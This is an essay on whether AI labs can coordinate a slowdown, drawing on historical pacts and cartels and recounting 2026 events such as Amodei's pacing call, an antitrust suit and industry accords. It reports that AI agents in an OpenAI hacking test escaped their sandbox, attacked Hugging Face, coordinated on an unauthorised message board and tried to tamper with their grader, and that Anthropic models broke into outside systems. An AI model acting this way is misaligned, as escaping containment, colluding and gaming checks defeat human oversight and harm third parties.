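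Joliot refused because he believed in open science and his team needed to publish first to win money for research on nuclear power. The team also doubted that everyone else would comply. Szilard had written in February that a cable might follow, but two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy, and no cable came for weeks. When it came, the plan seemed to be the idea of two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart suggests that the French might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, says that Joliot refused apparently because the *Physical Review* had published a letter submitted before all the Americans had joined. On either account, the pact failed largely because the French could not be confident that the others would keep it.

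A second attempt succeeded a year later, in the spring of 1940, when American scientists set up a committee to advise journal editors who were unsure whether to publish a paper. Participation was voluntary, and the official history calls the arrangement very successful. It needed the cooperation of only one country's editors, and by then there was a war in Europe. The results kept secret included Fermi's measurement of how carbon absorbs neutrons, so the German physicist Walther Bothe, who had probably tested impure carbon, had no published figure to check his own against.

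### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would own or control every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mines to reactors. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. In December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, and the plan went no further.

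The plan dealt well with detection. Only the authority could run a uranium plant, so inspectors who found anyone else running one wouldn't have to prove that they wanted a bomb. But the plan failed before anyone could cheat. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. Under Baruch's timetable, it would have opened its territory to inspectors and given up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make more. In the repeated game, the Soviet Union would have gained less from the pact than from having no pact (c was lower than p), so faster detection would not have helped. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

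The same difficulty could arise with AI. A pact that froze frontier AI at its present level would keep the second-placed country behind. If the pact let that country catch up first, the leader would have to give up its lead.

### The Asilomar conference

Biologists did better with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter that asked researchers everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stronger containment for more dangerous experiments, but that a few experiments should remain banned.

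Biologists gain little from results they can't publish, so colleagues and journals could notice forbidden experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the conference's recommendations into rules for the research it funded, so violators could lose their grants. Detection was still imperfect. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the rat insulin gene put it into a carrier that the NIH had not yet approved. The team said it had destroyed the material, and the journal *Science* revealed the breach months later.

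The scientists ended the pause themselves at Asilomar once they had agreed on precautions, and the NIH relaxed its rules as the experiments proved less dangerous than people had feared. The pause also required little sacrifice, since it delayed a researcher's work by only some months. Anyone who broke it could hope for a prize-winning paper, but not for permanent power over other biologists. Asilomar is good evidence that competitors can stop briefly while they work out safety rules, but it doesn't show whether they would stop when one of them might win everything by continuing.

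### How long cartels last

Cartels, in which rival firms agree to raise prices or divide up a market, provide many more cases. Their aims are usually bad for the public, but their members face the same temptation to cheat. In their 2006 survey, Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels last about five years on average, though many collapse within a year and many others last between five and ten.

Levenstein and Suslow later studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), they found that these cartels lasted an average of 8.1 years, with a median of 7. The cartels had seven members on average, and most were in industries that a few firms dominated, as Olson would have expected. Those with many members often relied on a trade association to organise them. Very short cartels may escape detection, so the 8.1-year average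 is probably too high for cartels in general.

Four in five of these cartels exchanged figures on sales, production and prices to check on one another. Some paid outsiders to do it, such as Fides, a Zurich company that collected reports from cartonboard makers and sent back only the totals. Dividing up territory made checking easier still. The Swiss firm Roche could follow a partner's sales of vitamin B2 in Japanese export statistics, because no other member made it in Japan. Members rarely shared their costs, so they could show one another whether they were obeying without revealing how strong a competitor each of them was. Members of an AI pact would need to do the same.

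Cartel members often cheated, but cheating was the main cause of collapse in only six cases, while nearly 80% of the cartels ended when the authorities intervened. Members may still have betrayed some of those cartels, since a firm that reports its own cartel can escape punishment and can therefore use the authorities to leave one that is no longer profitable. The French company Rhône-Poulenc gave evidence about a cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive, which an outside competitor had made nearly useless. It didn't mention a cartel in another chemical, methylglucamine, where it and one partner controlled the whole world market.

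Only 19% of the cartels punished members who cheated, and those cartels were more likely to break up. A third had a plan to compensate members who sold less than their quota, and these were less likely to break up. Cartels also broke up more often when a member was close to bankruptcy, because such a firm needs money now and does not expect to survive long enough for the others to punish it. In the model, this firm has a low δ. A lab that owes large sums for computing it has already ordered might be in a similar position if its revenue stopped growing.

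Outsiders are often a greater threat to an agreement than members who cheat. The 2006 survey lists new competitors and disputes over how to share the gains as the most common causes of failure. In the market for vitamin B6, Chinese producers raised their share from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the cartel gave up. Developers of open-weight models could undermine an AI slowdown in the same way if only the leading labs had joined it.

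### Grace's case that restraint is common

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks that people worried about AI gave up on slowing it down too early. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that countries often hold back valuable technologies for safety or ethical reasons. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also notes that countries as different as China and the United States have come to set similar limits on altering human embryos, without any explicit agreement to do so. China imprisoned a Chinese scientist who edited the genes of babies.

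Restraint of this kind doesn't need a pact. Grace's comic example is that the whole world avoids eating sand, because nearly everyone can see it's a bad idea. If powerful AI would probably kill the people who built it, good information alone might stop most of them. In one of her games, building AI costs 1, and if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that destroys 10 for both players. If there is no disaster, a lone builder takes 10 from the other player. Each player should then do whatever the other does. With the other figures unchanged, a lone builder comes out ahead only if the chance of disaster is below 45%.

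Grace also doubts that a cautious lab should speed up because its rival is reckless. In one example, the rival works only on capability, and an uncontrolled AI has a 7% chance of causing doom. The cautious lab can race for an even chance of winning, or work only on safety and be sure to lose. It does better by working on safety, because the rival gets half the benefit of that work and will be the one that builds the AI. This result depends on the rival using the research, and Grace says her conclusions change with the numbers.

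Her list shows that economic value alone doesn't make a technology unstoppable. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because a country that cloned people or dimmed the sun while others held back would not have gained a decisive lead. Weapons are a closer comparison, and their record is mixed. Abraham and colleagues cite the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention as a case of adversaries choosing restraint together. But the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which Moscow did not admit until 1992.

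## The AI companies' call to slow down in September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down, and the leaders of three rival labs agreed with him the same day. The heads of the labs have not signed a treaty, but this is the closest thing so far to a real test of whether a small, powerful group would try to hold AI back.

### The summer before the essay

Anthropic had already called in early June for the industry to slow or suspend development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). The subject became more urgent in July. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) could hack, and about 1,200 of them escaped from the test's isolated environment, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight. Hundreds attacked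 Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to tamper with the system grading them. The same month, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its own models had reached the live internet and broken into other organisations' systems.

More than 1,000 employees of frontier labs, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, which dates the statement to July. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry body that would test frontier models and might one day coordinate a slowdown. Elon Musk suggested that labs inspect one another's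 models before release. Late in July, Sam Altman said developers might have to slow down voluntarily to let society catch up.

On 18 August OpenAI, acting alone, announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It also delayed parts of its next model, Astra. It later judged that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person directing each step. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Business Standard reports that he wanted the industry to make its safety work keep pace with this progress or coordinate a slowdown.

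Two resignations from Anthropic added to the pressure. Jon Benton accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety". On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but he also called Anthropic the most responsible company.

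By the end of July, all four leaders had supported some kind of brake or outside check. That alone makes their agreement within hours on 12 September less surprising than it looked, and three of the labs were also already holding talks.

### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a more capable swarm of agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

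He thought that earlier proposals for a pause, in 2023, had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show both what goes wrong and how to fix it, so he believes an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

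1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They verify that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
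3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Pacing means slowing development without halting it. Holland & Knight explains that companies might limit the compute they use for training, how they structure training runs, or how far they let AI improve AI. They might also agree on checkpoints: if a model could break into computers at a certain rate, it would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer went further.

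ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes how Amodei ranked possible agreements between countries by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Requiring tests before release would be harder, and setting a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast, and compared this to treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent. He also wanted to keep China behind. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backed restrictions on selling it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures against copying American models.

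### Who agreed, and to what

Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026) prints the whole post, which sets no limit on what OpenAI would train. Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That proposal is much weaker, since it would do nothing about a model that escapes during testing. Hassabis said the essay pointed towards the "right path forward" and linked it to his idea for a standards body.

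Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, responded without endorsing the call. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that he argued labs already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because customers won't buy a dangerous product. This incentive works for dangers that customers can see and that affect them, but less well for dangers to everyone else, like the attack on Hugging Face.

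Amodei had written that the government should enable talks between labs by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption from antitrust law, which protects competition. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. These talks count as open coordination because the labs acknowledged them, but the public learned of them only after they had begun.

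### The backlash

President Trump called the campaign a "SICK conspiracy" and the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". David Sacks, the White House adviser, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being a duopoly that wanted an excuse to build a cartel. Jensen Huang of Nvidia still saw safety as an engineering problem. He may be right about many dangers, but his company sells chips that customers would need less urgently in a slowdown.

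Chinese officials and state media saw the call as an American plan to hold China back. Tom's Hardware reports that *China Daily* complained of a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. In his essay, Amodei gave them grounds for suspicion by asking China to cooperate while also asking Washington to deny China chips. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) notes that he acknowledged this tension.

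Officials were also sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who often criticises large technology companies, refused to support one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that leading firms would use it to keep others out, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The labs' lobbying may have added to this suspicion. Amodei's essay asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown.

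### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or jointly cut output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason," weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

An agreement to improve AI models more slowly closely resembles an agreement to cut output, and a safety motive may not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association had banned engineers from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering leads to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence. It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good, so an association could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition is harmful.

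Some lawyers think a slowdown could still be legal. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and helps competition. He adds that the law permits restrictions that support a legitimate joint project. For example, two labs that jointly build a test for biological-weapon risks might agree not to release new models until the test is ready. An agreement simply to wait six months would not support any such project. John Bergmayer, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, thinks the labs limited their options by talking about slowing down when they could have emphasised joint safety work that happened to cause delays.

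One risk of common standards is that AI labs could treat an agreed safety minimum as the most that any of them has to do. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for similar conduct, because they had worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

The labs also had little official guidance. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and they had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. After Amodei's essay, Stanley Woodward, the head of the antitrust division, offered to meet any lab with a concern and pointed to a 2014 policy that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. That policy would probably cover warnings about escaped agents, but it offers little guidance on how fast to train the next model. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's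 *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts about an exemption in November. Most opposed one but welcomed guidance. One said industries had long used safety as an excuse for standards that shut out competitors.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's lab, SpaceXAI. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the four companies agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions worth less. They want to represent everyone in the United States who has bought an individual subscription since 12 September. They seek triple damages and an order against joint limits on development speed, compute, training or release dates.

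The plaintiffs, who have no leaked emails, allege that the companies made their agreement entirely in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They also cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". That argument closely follows the engineers' case.

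The plaintiffs object to rivals setting the pace of AI development among themselves. They accept that AI needs to slow down for safety, and they do not allege that the labs are faking their fears. They also don't object if a company slows down on its own, or if the companies ask Congress, the White House or an agency for rules or even an antitrust exemption, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) explains.

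Proving an agreement may be difficult. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that plaintiffs need facts that suggest an agreement, because rivals often behave alike for reasons of their own. This is close to the difference between open coordination and shared interest. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs, but agreeing with an opinion is not a promise to act on it. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something, so the companies' best defence may be that nobody slowed down, which would be awkward to argue after calling for a slowdown.

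No judge had ruled on the allegations by 21 September, according to Arab 48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026). In mid-November, the Chamber's experts still treated the legality of such a slowdown as an open question.

### From the second pause to the Paris Call

OpenAI paused again eight days after Altman endorsed pacing. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

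On 29 September, about two weeks after Trump had dismissed the danger, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The accord has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers of control:

- monitoring of models during training and use
- an internal team that checks the monitoring
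- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board

Companies choose their own auditors and testing methods, so one lab's audit may be much weaker than another's. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord adopted Amodei's idea of outside evaluators but left out his limits on the rate of progress.

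The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security did much the same in November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. With so many major developers missing, even a strict version would have had too few members to be a stable pact.

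### The first proposed limit

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He wants companies to assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and he wants the government to be able to block either step. This goes further than his June plan, which was mainly about blocking releases. But he calls an outright pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

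The same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

They suggested measuring models by perplexity, an idea that came from Pachocki. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the words that actually come next. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, and if it improves to 1/10, its perplexity falls to 10. Because better predictions mean lower perplexity, a limit would set a minimum that models may not go below without approval.

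Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published the company's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. That seems plausible, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a lab that had reached the limit could still use it to improve its models.

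Kaplan's objections may be sound and also serve Anthropic's interests. The choice of measure determines which lab has to stop first, so each lab has a reason to object to a measure that would require it to stop early. Many cartels have broken up over how to share the gains, and labs may quarrel in the same way over how to share the burden of a limit.

### Whether development slowed

The best evidence on the call's effect is METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast in October 2026, a month after Amodei's essay, as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The estimate shows that any effect of the call was small compared with the acceleration, but it doesn't rule out an effect, because most of the speed-up probably came before the essay.

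The models released since then show a similar pattern. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, completed 41.3% of the freelance projects in a test called the Remote Labor Index at least as well as a professional, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. Fable and Opus are separate product lines, so the two months between them may not explain the whole gap. On 1 December Britain's AI Security Institute reported that two versions of Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with their safeguards off and nobody defending the network. OpenAI's summer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

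OpenAI and Anthropic did delay some work. OpenAI's two pauses totaled less than four weeks, and the first covered only some of its training. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes the post in which Amodei announced the delay. If Anthropic is moving at twice its old speed, six weeks now equals about twelve weeks of progress at the old speed, though its researchers presumably kept working on other things.

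These delays are short compared with Amodei's goal of an extra year or two. A six-week delay would gain about an eighth of a year. If models of the kind he fears are a year away at the present pace, the labs would have to go half as fast to gain one extra year. By METR's estimate, that would only return Anthropic to its speed of 2024 and 2025, which people did not consider slow at the time. The labs delayed particular models and tightened their security, but there is no sign that the frontier as a whole slowed down.

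### Regulatory capture, bootleggers and Baptists

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation because a government can keep out competitors in ways a company can't. One of his examples was the board that licensed American airlines. It had not allowed a new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Regulatory capture can happen without bribery, such as when officials rely on the established companies for information or write rules that only those companies can afford to follow.

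Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the FTC, added in 1983 that such rules often need moral supporters too. His example was a law against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists support the law because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it closes their legal competitors for a day. The bootleggers can profit without ever meeting the Baptists, who give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law.

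The investor Marc Andreessen, who later funded the campaign for light regulation, applied Yandle's idea to AI in 2023, casting safety researchers as the Baptists and the leading labs as the bootleggers. The comparison is useful, but it fits Amodei awkwardly because he could be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. It also doesn't show whether a rule is good, since a ban on Sunday liquor sales may reduce drunkenness even though bootleggers like it.

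### Three readings of the motive

The labs' leaders may be truly alarmed, seeking commercial advantage, or looking for relief from a race that none of them dares to quit alone. These motives can coexist, but each would lead to somewhat different behaviour.

| Motive | Behaviour that would support it | Behaviour that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere alarm | Accepting large losses alone, and letting evaluators publish bad news | Dropping promises once they become expensive |
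| Regulatory capture | Seeking rules that burden newcomers, and protection from lawsuits | Seeking rules that bind itself and spare small firms |
| Relief from the race | Slowing down when rivals do, and wanting to check on them | Refusing a verifiable limit that binds everyone equally |

The best evidence of alarm comes from people with something to lose. Coxon gave up a career at two of the leading labs, and many of the 1,000 employees who signed the July statement presumably own shares in the companies they want to slow. OpenAI put off its public share sale for the year while it continued its safety work, ABC News reports. Anthropic went ahead with its own, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The evaluators have started work at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs are not giving them the full employee-like access they promised,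 partly to protect trade secrets.

Critics who suspect capture point out that Anthropic was ahead when it asked everyone to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but doesn't want a company to police a race it is winning. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is about 0.3% of Anthropic's sales at its third-quarter rate, but a similar bill could ruin a small lab. The magazine also questions METR's independence, because a co-founder of one of METR's funders works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and it criticized Anthropic's August risk report, which suggests that the connection has not made it lenient.

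Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from setting stricter rules, and he wants companies to remain liable in court even if they follow the rules. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want the opposite on both points. The capture argument is stronger for his China policy. Restrictions on chips and on copying American models would hold back the Chinese labs that make the best open-weight models, which compete with Anthropic on price. But he could also support those restrictions purely because he fears the Chinese government, so we can't tell from his support which motive matters more.

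The wish for relief from the race explains the most about the call. It explains why rivals in different positions agreed within hours, and why the July signers complained about the pressure not to slow down alone. It also explains why so little slowed afterwards, since no binding limit on everyone followed. Alarm is probably why at least Amodei and many employees wanted that relief. The evidence for either motive is weakest for Musk, because he expected research to continue anyway and a lab that is behind gains when the leaders wait.

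Better evidence of the companies' motives may come from the lawsuit. If the court doesn't dismiss it, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages, which might show whether executives talked about danger or about competitors. The negotiations over a limit may also provide evidence, because it would be hard to accuse a lab of regulatory capture if it accepted a limit that would stop its own next model before anyone else's. If Anthropic fell behind and still wanted everyone to slow down, that would show little, because a lab that is behind also gains from a slowdown. But commercial advantage would be a poor explanation if Anthropic delayed its own models while behind.

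## How to test claims of a secret plan

Most people who suspect a secret plan can't demand the labs' internal messages, so they have to rely on public evidence. The first step is to check whether the accusation describes a hidden agreement. President Trump called the labs' September campaign a conspiracy, although the labs had made their case in public essays and posts. Several accusations that are argued more carefully don't describe a secret plan either.

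### Thiel on fear and world government

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, thinks that fear of technology could lead people to accept a world government they could never escape. He often makes the point through the Antichrist, a figure in Christian prophecy who rules before the end of the world. In an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, he said that two novels from the early 1900s imagine the Antichrist taking over the world but never explain why people submit to him. Thiel thinks the weapons invented since then supply the missing explanation:

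1. People fear that nuclear weapons, pandemics or AI will destroy the world.
2. The usual answer is a world authority strong enough to stop anyone from building dangerous things.
3. To stop people from programming AI, it would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere".
4. People who are frightened enough will accept this in exchange for safety.

Such a state would have no rivals to check it, and Thiel compared it to "East Germany with no escape". He accepts that the technologies are dangerous but thinks not developing them is more dangerous, because politics turns nasty and autocratic when an economy stops growing. Deseret News (2025) quotes him describing "global compute governance" as part of the same danger.

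The Week's *Religion* reports that Thiel has called people who want to restrain technology "legionnaires of the Antichrist" and named Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that Thiel's legionnaires don't know what they are helping to build. Thiel is therefore predicting where fear leads, and his prediction could come true without a conspiracy.

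Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who now runs MIRI, openly call for an international ban on building superintelligence. In a bestselling book, they argue that countries should enforce the ban even at the risk of nuclear war. They answer Thiel that superintelligence would kill everyone, which is worse than any government. Lichtenberg objects that Thiel's Antichrist looks just like the people who want to regulate Thiel's investments, though he doesn't think Thiel is insincere.

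The third step is the weakest, because inspectors can count the chips in large data centres without reading anyone's keystrokes. But if better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, a ban would eventually have to cover much smaller computers, and Thiel's worry would become more realistic. The agreements of 2026 don't come close to such a ban, since neither the White House accord nor the Paris Call is enforceable.

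### Andreessen and Sacks on officials and labs

Marc Andreessen's accusation comes closer to describing a plan. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Biden administration officials met with him in the spring of 2024, said they wanted "a small number of large companies" to build AI under complete government control, and told him not to bother with startups. Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI* transcribes the clip. In TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was 'very scared' after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), he calls the meetings "absolutely horrifying" and a key reason he endorsed Trump.

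If the officials had such a plan, they did little to hide it from Andreessen, an investor whose business it would have ruined. TechCrunch reported that Sam Altman, who was in other meetings with the administration, said he had never heard anything like it. His statement is weak evidence against a plan, because OpenAI would probably have been one of the chosen companies. The Commerce Department's July 2024 advice against restricting open-weight models for the time being is better evidence, because an administration that had already decided to shut out small developers would have had little reason to give it. An official may have predicted that only a few companies could afford frontier AI, and Andreessen may have mistaken this prediction for a policy.

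Andreessen doesn't object to elites as such. In The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he says every society in history has been an oligarchy because "small elites can organize and large majorities cannot", a claim close to Olson's argument about groups. When his interviewer asked whether he was a turncoat or had left a corrupt old oligarchy for a new one, he answered, "Both."

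David Sacks, the White House adviser, focuses on Anthropic, which he accused in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2026) reports that in March 2026 he endorsed Andreessen's account and added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. In the fullest version of the accusation, wealthy donors fund a network of alarmists who move between charities, government and Anthropic.

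Much of this is true but not secret. Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the government's AI safety institute, and Tarun Chhabra, from the National Security Council, both joined Anthropic, and Coefficient Giving publishes its grants. The question is whether these people warn about AI because they believe the warnings or because the warnings help Anthropic. Amodei replied in October 2025 that the California safety law his company had supported exempted firms with annual revenue below $500 million. The timing also counts against Sacks's claim, because donors, including Thiel, an early donor to MIRI, were funding warnings about AI long before Anthropic existed.

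### The claim that superintelligence is itself the scheme

Other critics accuse the people building AI. Heaven's MIT Technology Review article *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (2025) compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. Both survive failed predictions, promise a hidden truth to those who can see it, and offer salvation from the horrors of the world. Heaven says AGI is "not exactly" a conspiracy, but he asks whether Silicon Valley's leaders might be the puppet masters, since the idea serves their interests more than anyone else's. An executive at an AI company told the magazine that AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because if it were any further off, the company couldn't recruit people from top trading firms.

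James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities, similarly finds it suspicious that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. Slashdot's *Are Warnings of Superintelligence 'Inevitability' Masking a Grab for Power?* quotes his essay. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that those who warn most loudly of extinction have done as much as anyone to speed the industry up.

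There is good evidence that the warnings sped up AI development. Yudkowsky reportedly introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became one of its first big investors. Altman has said that Yudkowsky did more than anyone to accelerate AGI. But Yudkowsky wanted the opposite, so we can't reliably infer a warning's purpose from its effect.

The AI researcher David Krueger told Heaven that calling AGI an article of faith was "completely backwards", because the people with faith are those who are sure it won't come. Events since then have favoured Krueger. When Heaven wrote, he could point to the disappointing release of GPT-5, but within about a year AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis. To attract money and staff, executives can still exaggerate how close AGI is, but each has a reason to do so without any agreement, so that would be shared interest rather than a secret plan.

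### How long a secret lasts

A common reply to claims of a secret plan is that somebody would have talked. The physicist Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how soon. Suppose N people know a secret, and each has a chance p of exposing it in any year, whether on purpose or by accident. The chance that all of them keep it for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a constant yearly rate, so the chance of exposure within t years is

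L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)).

For 5,000 people and a p of 4 × 10⁻⁶, or four in a million, the yearly rate is about 0.0198. Over five years this comes to 0.099, and the chance of exposure is 1 − exp(−0.099), or about 9%. The result changes greatly with p:

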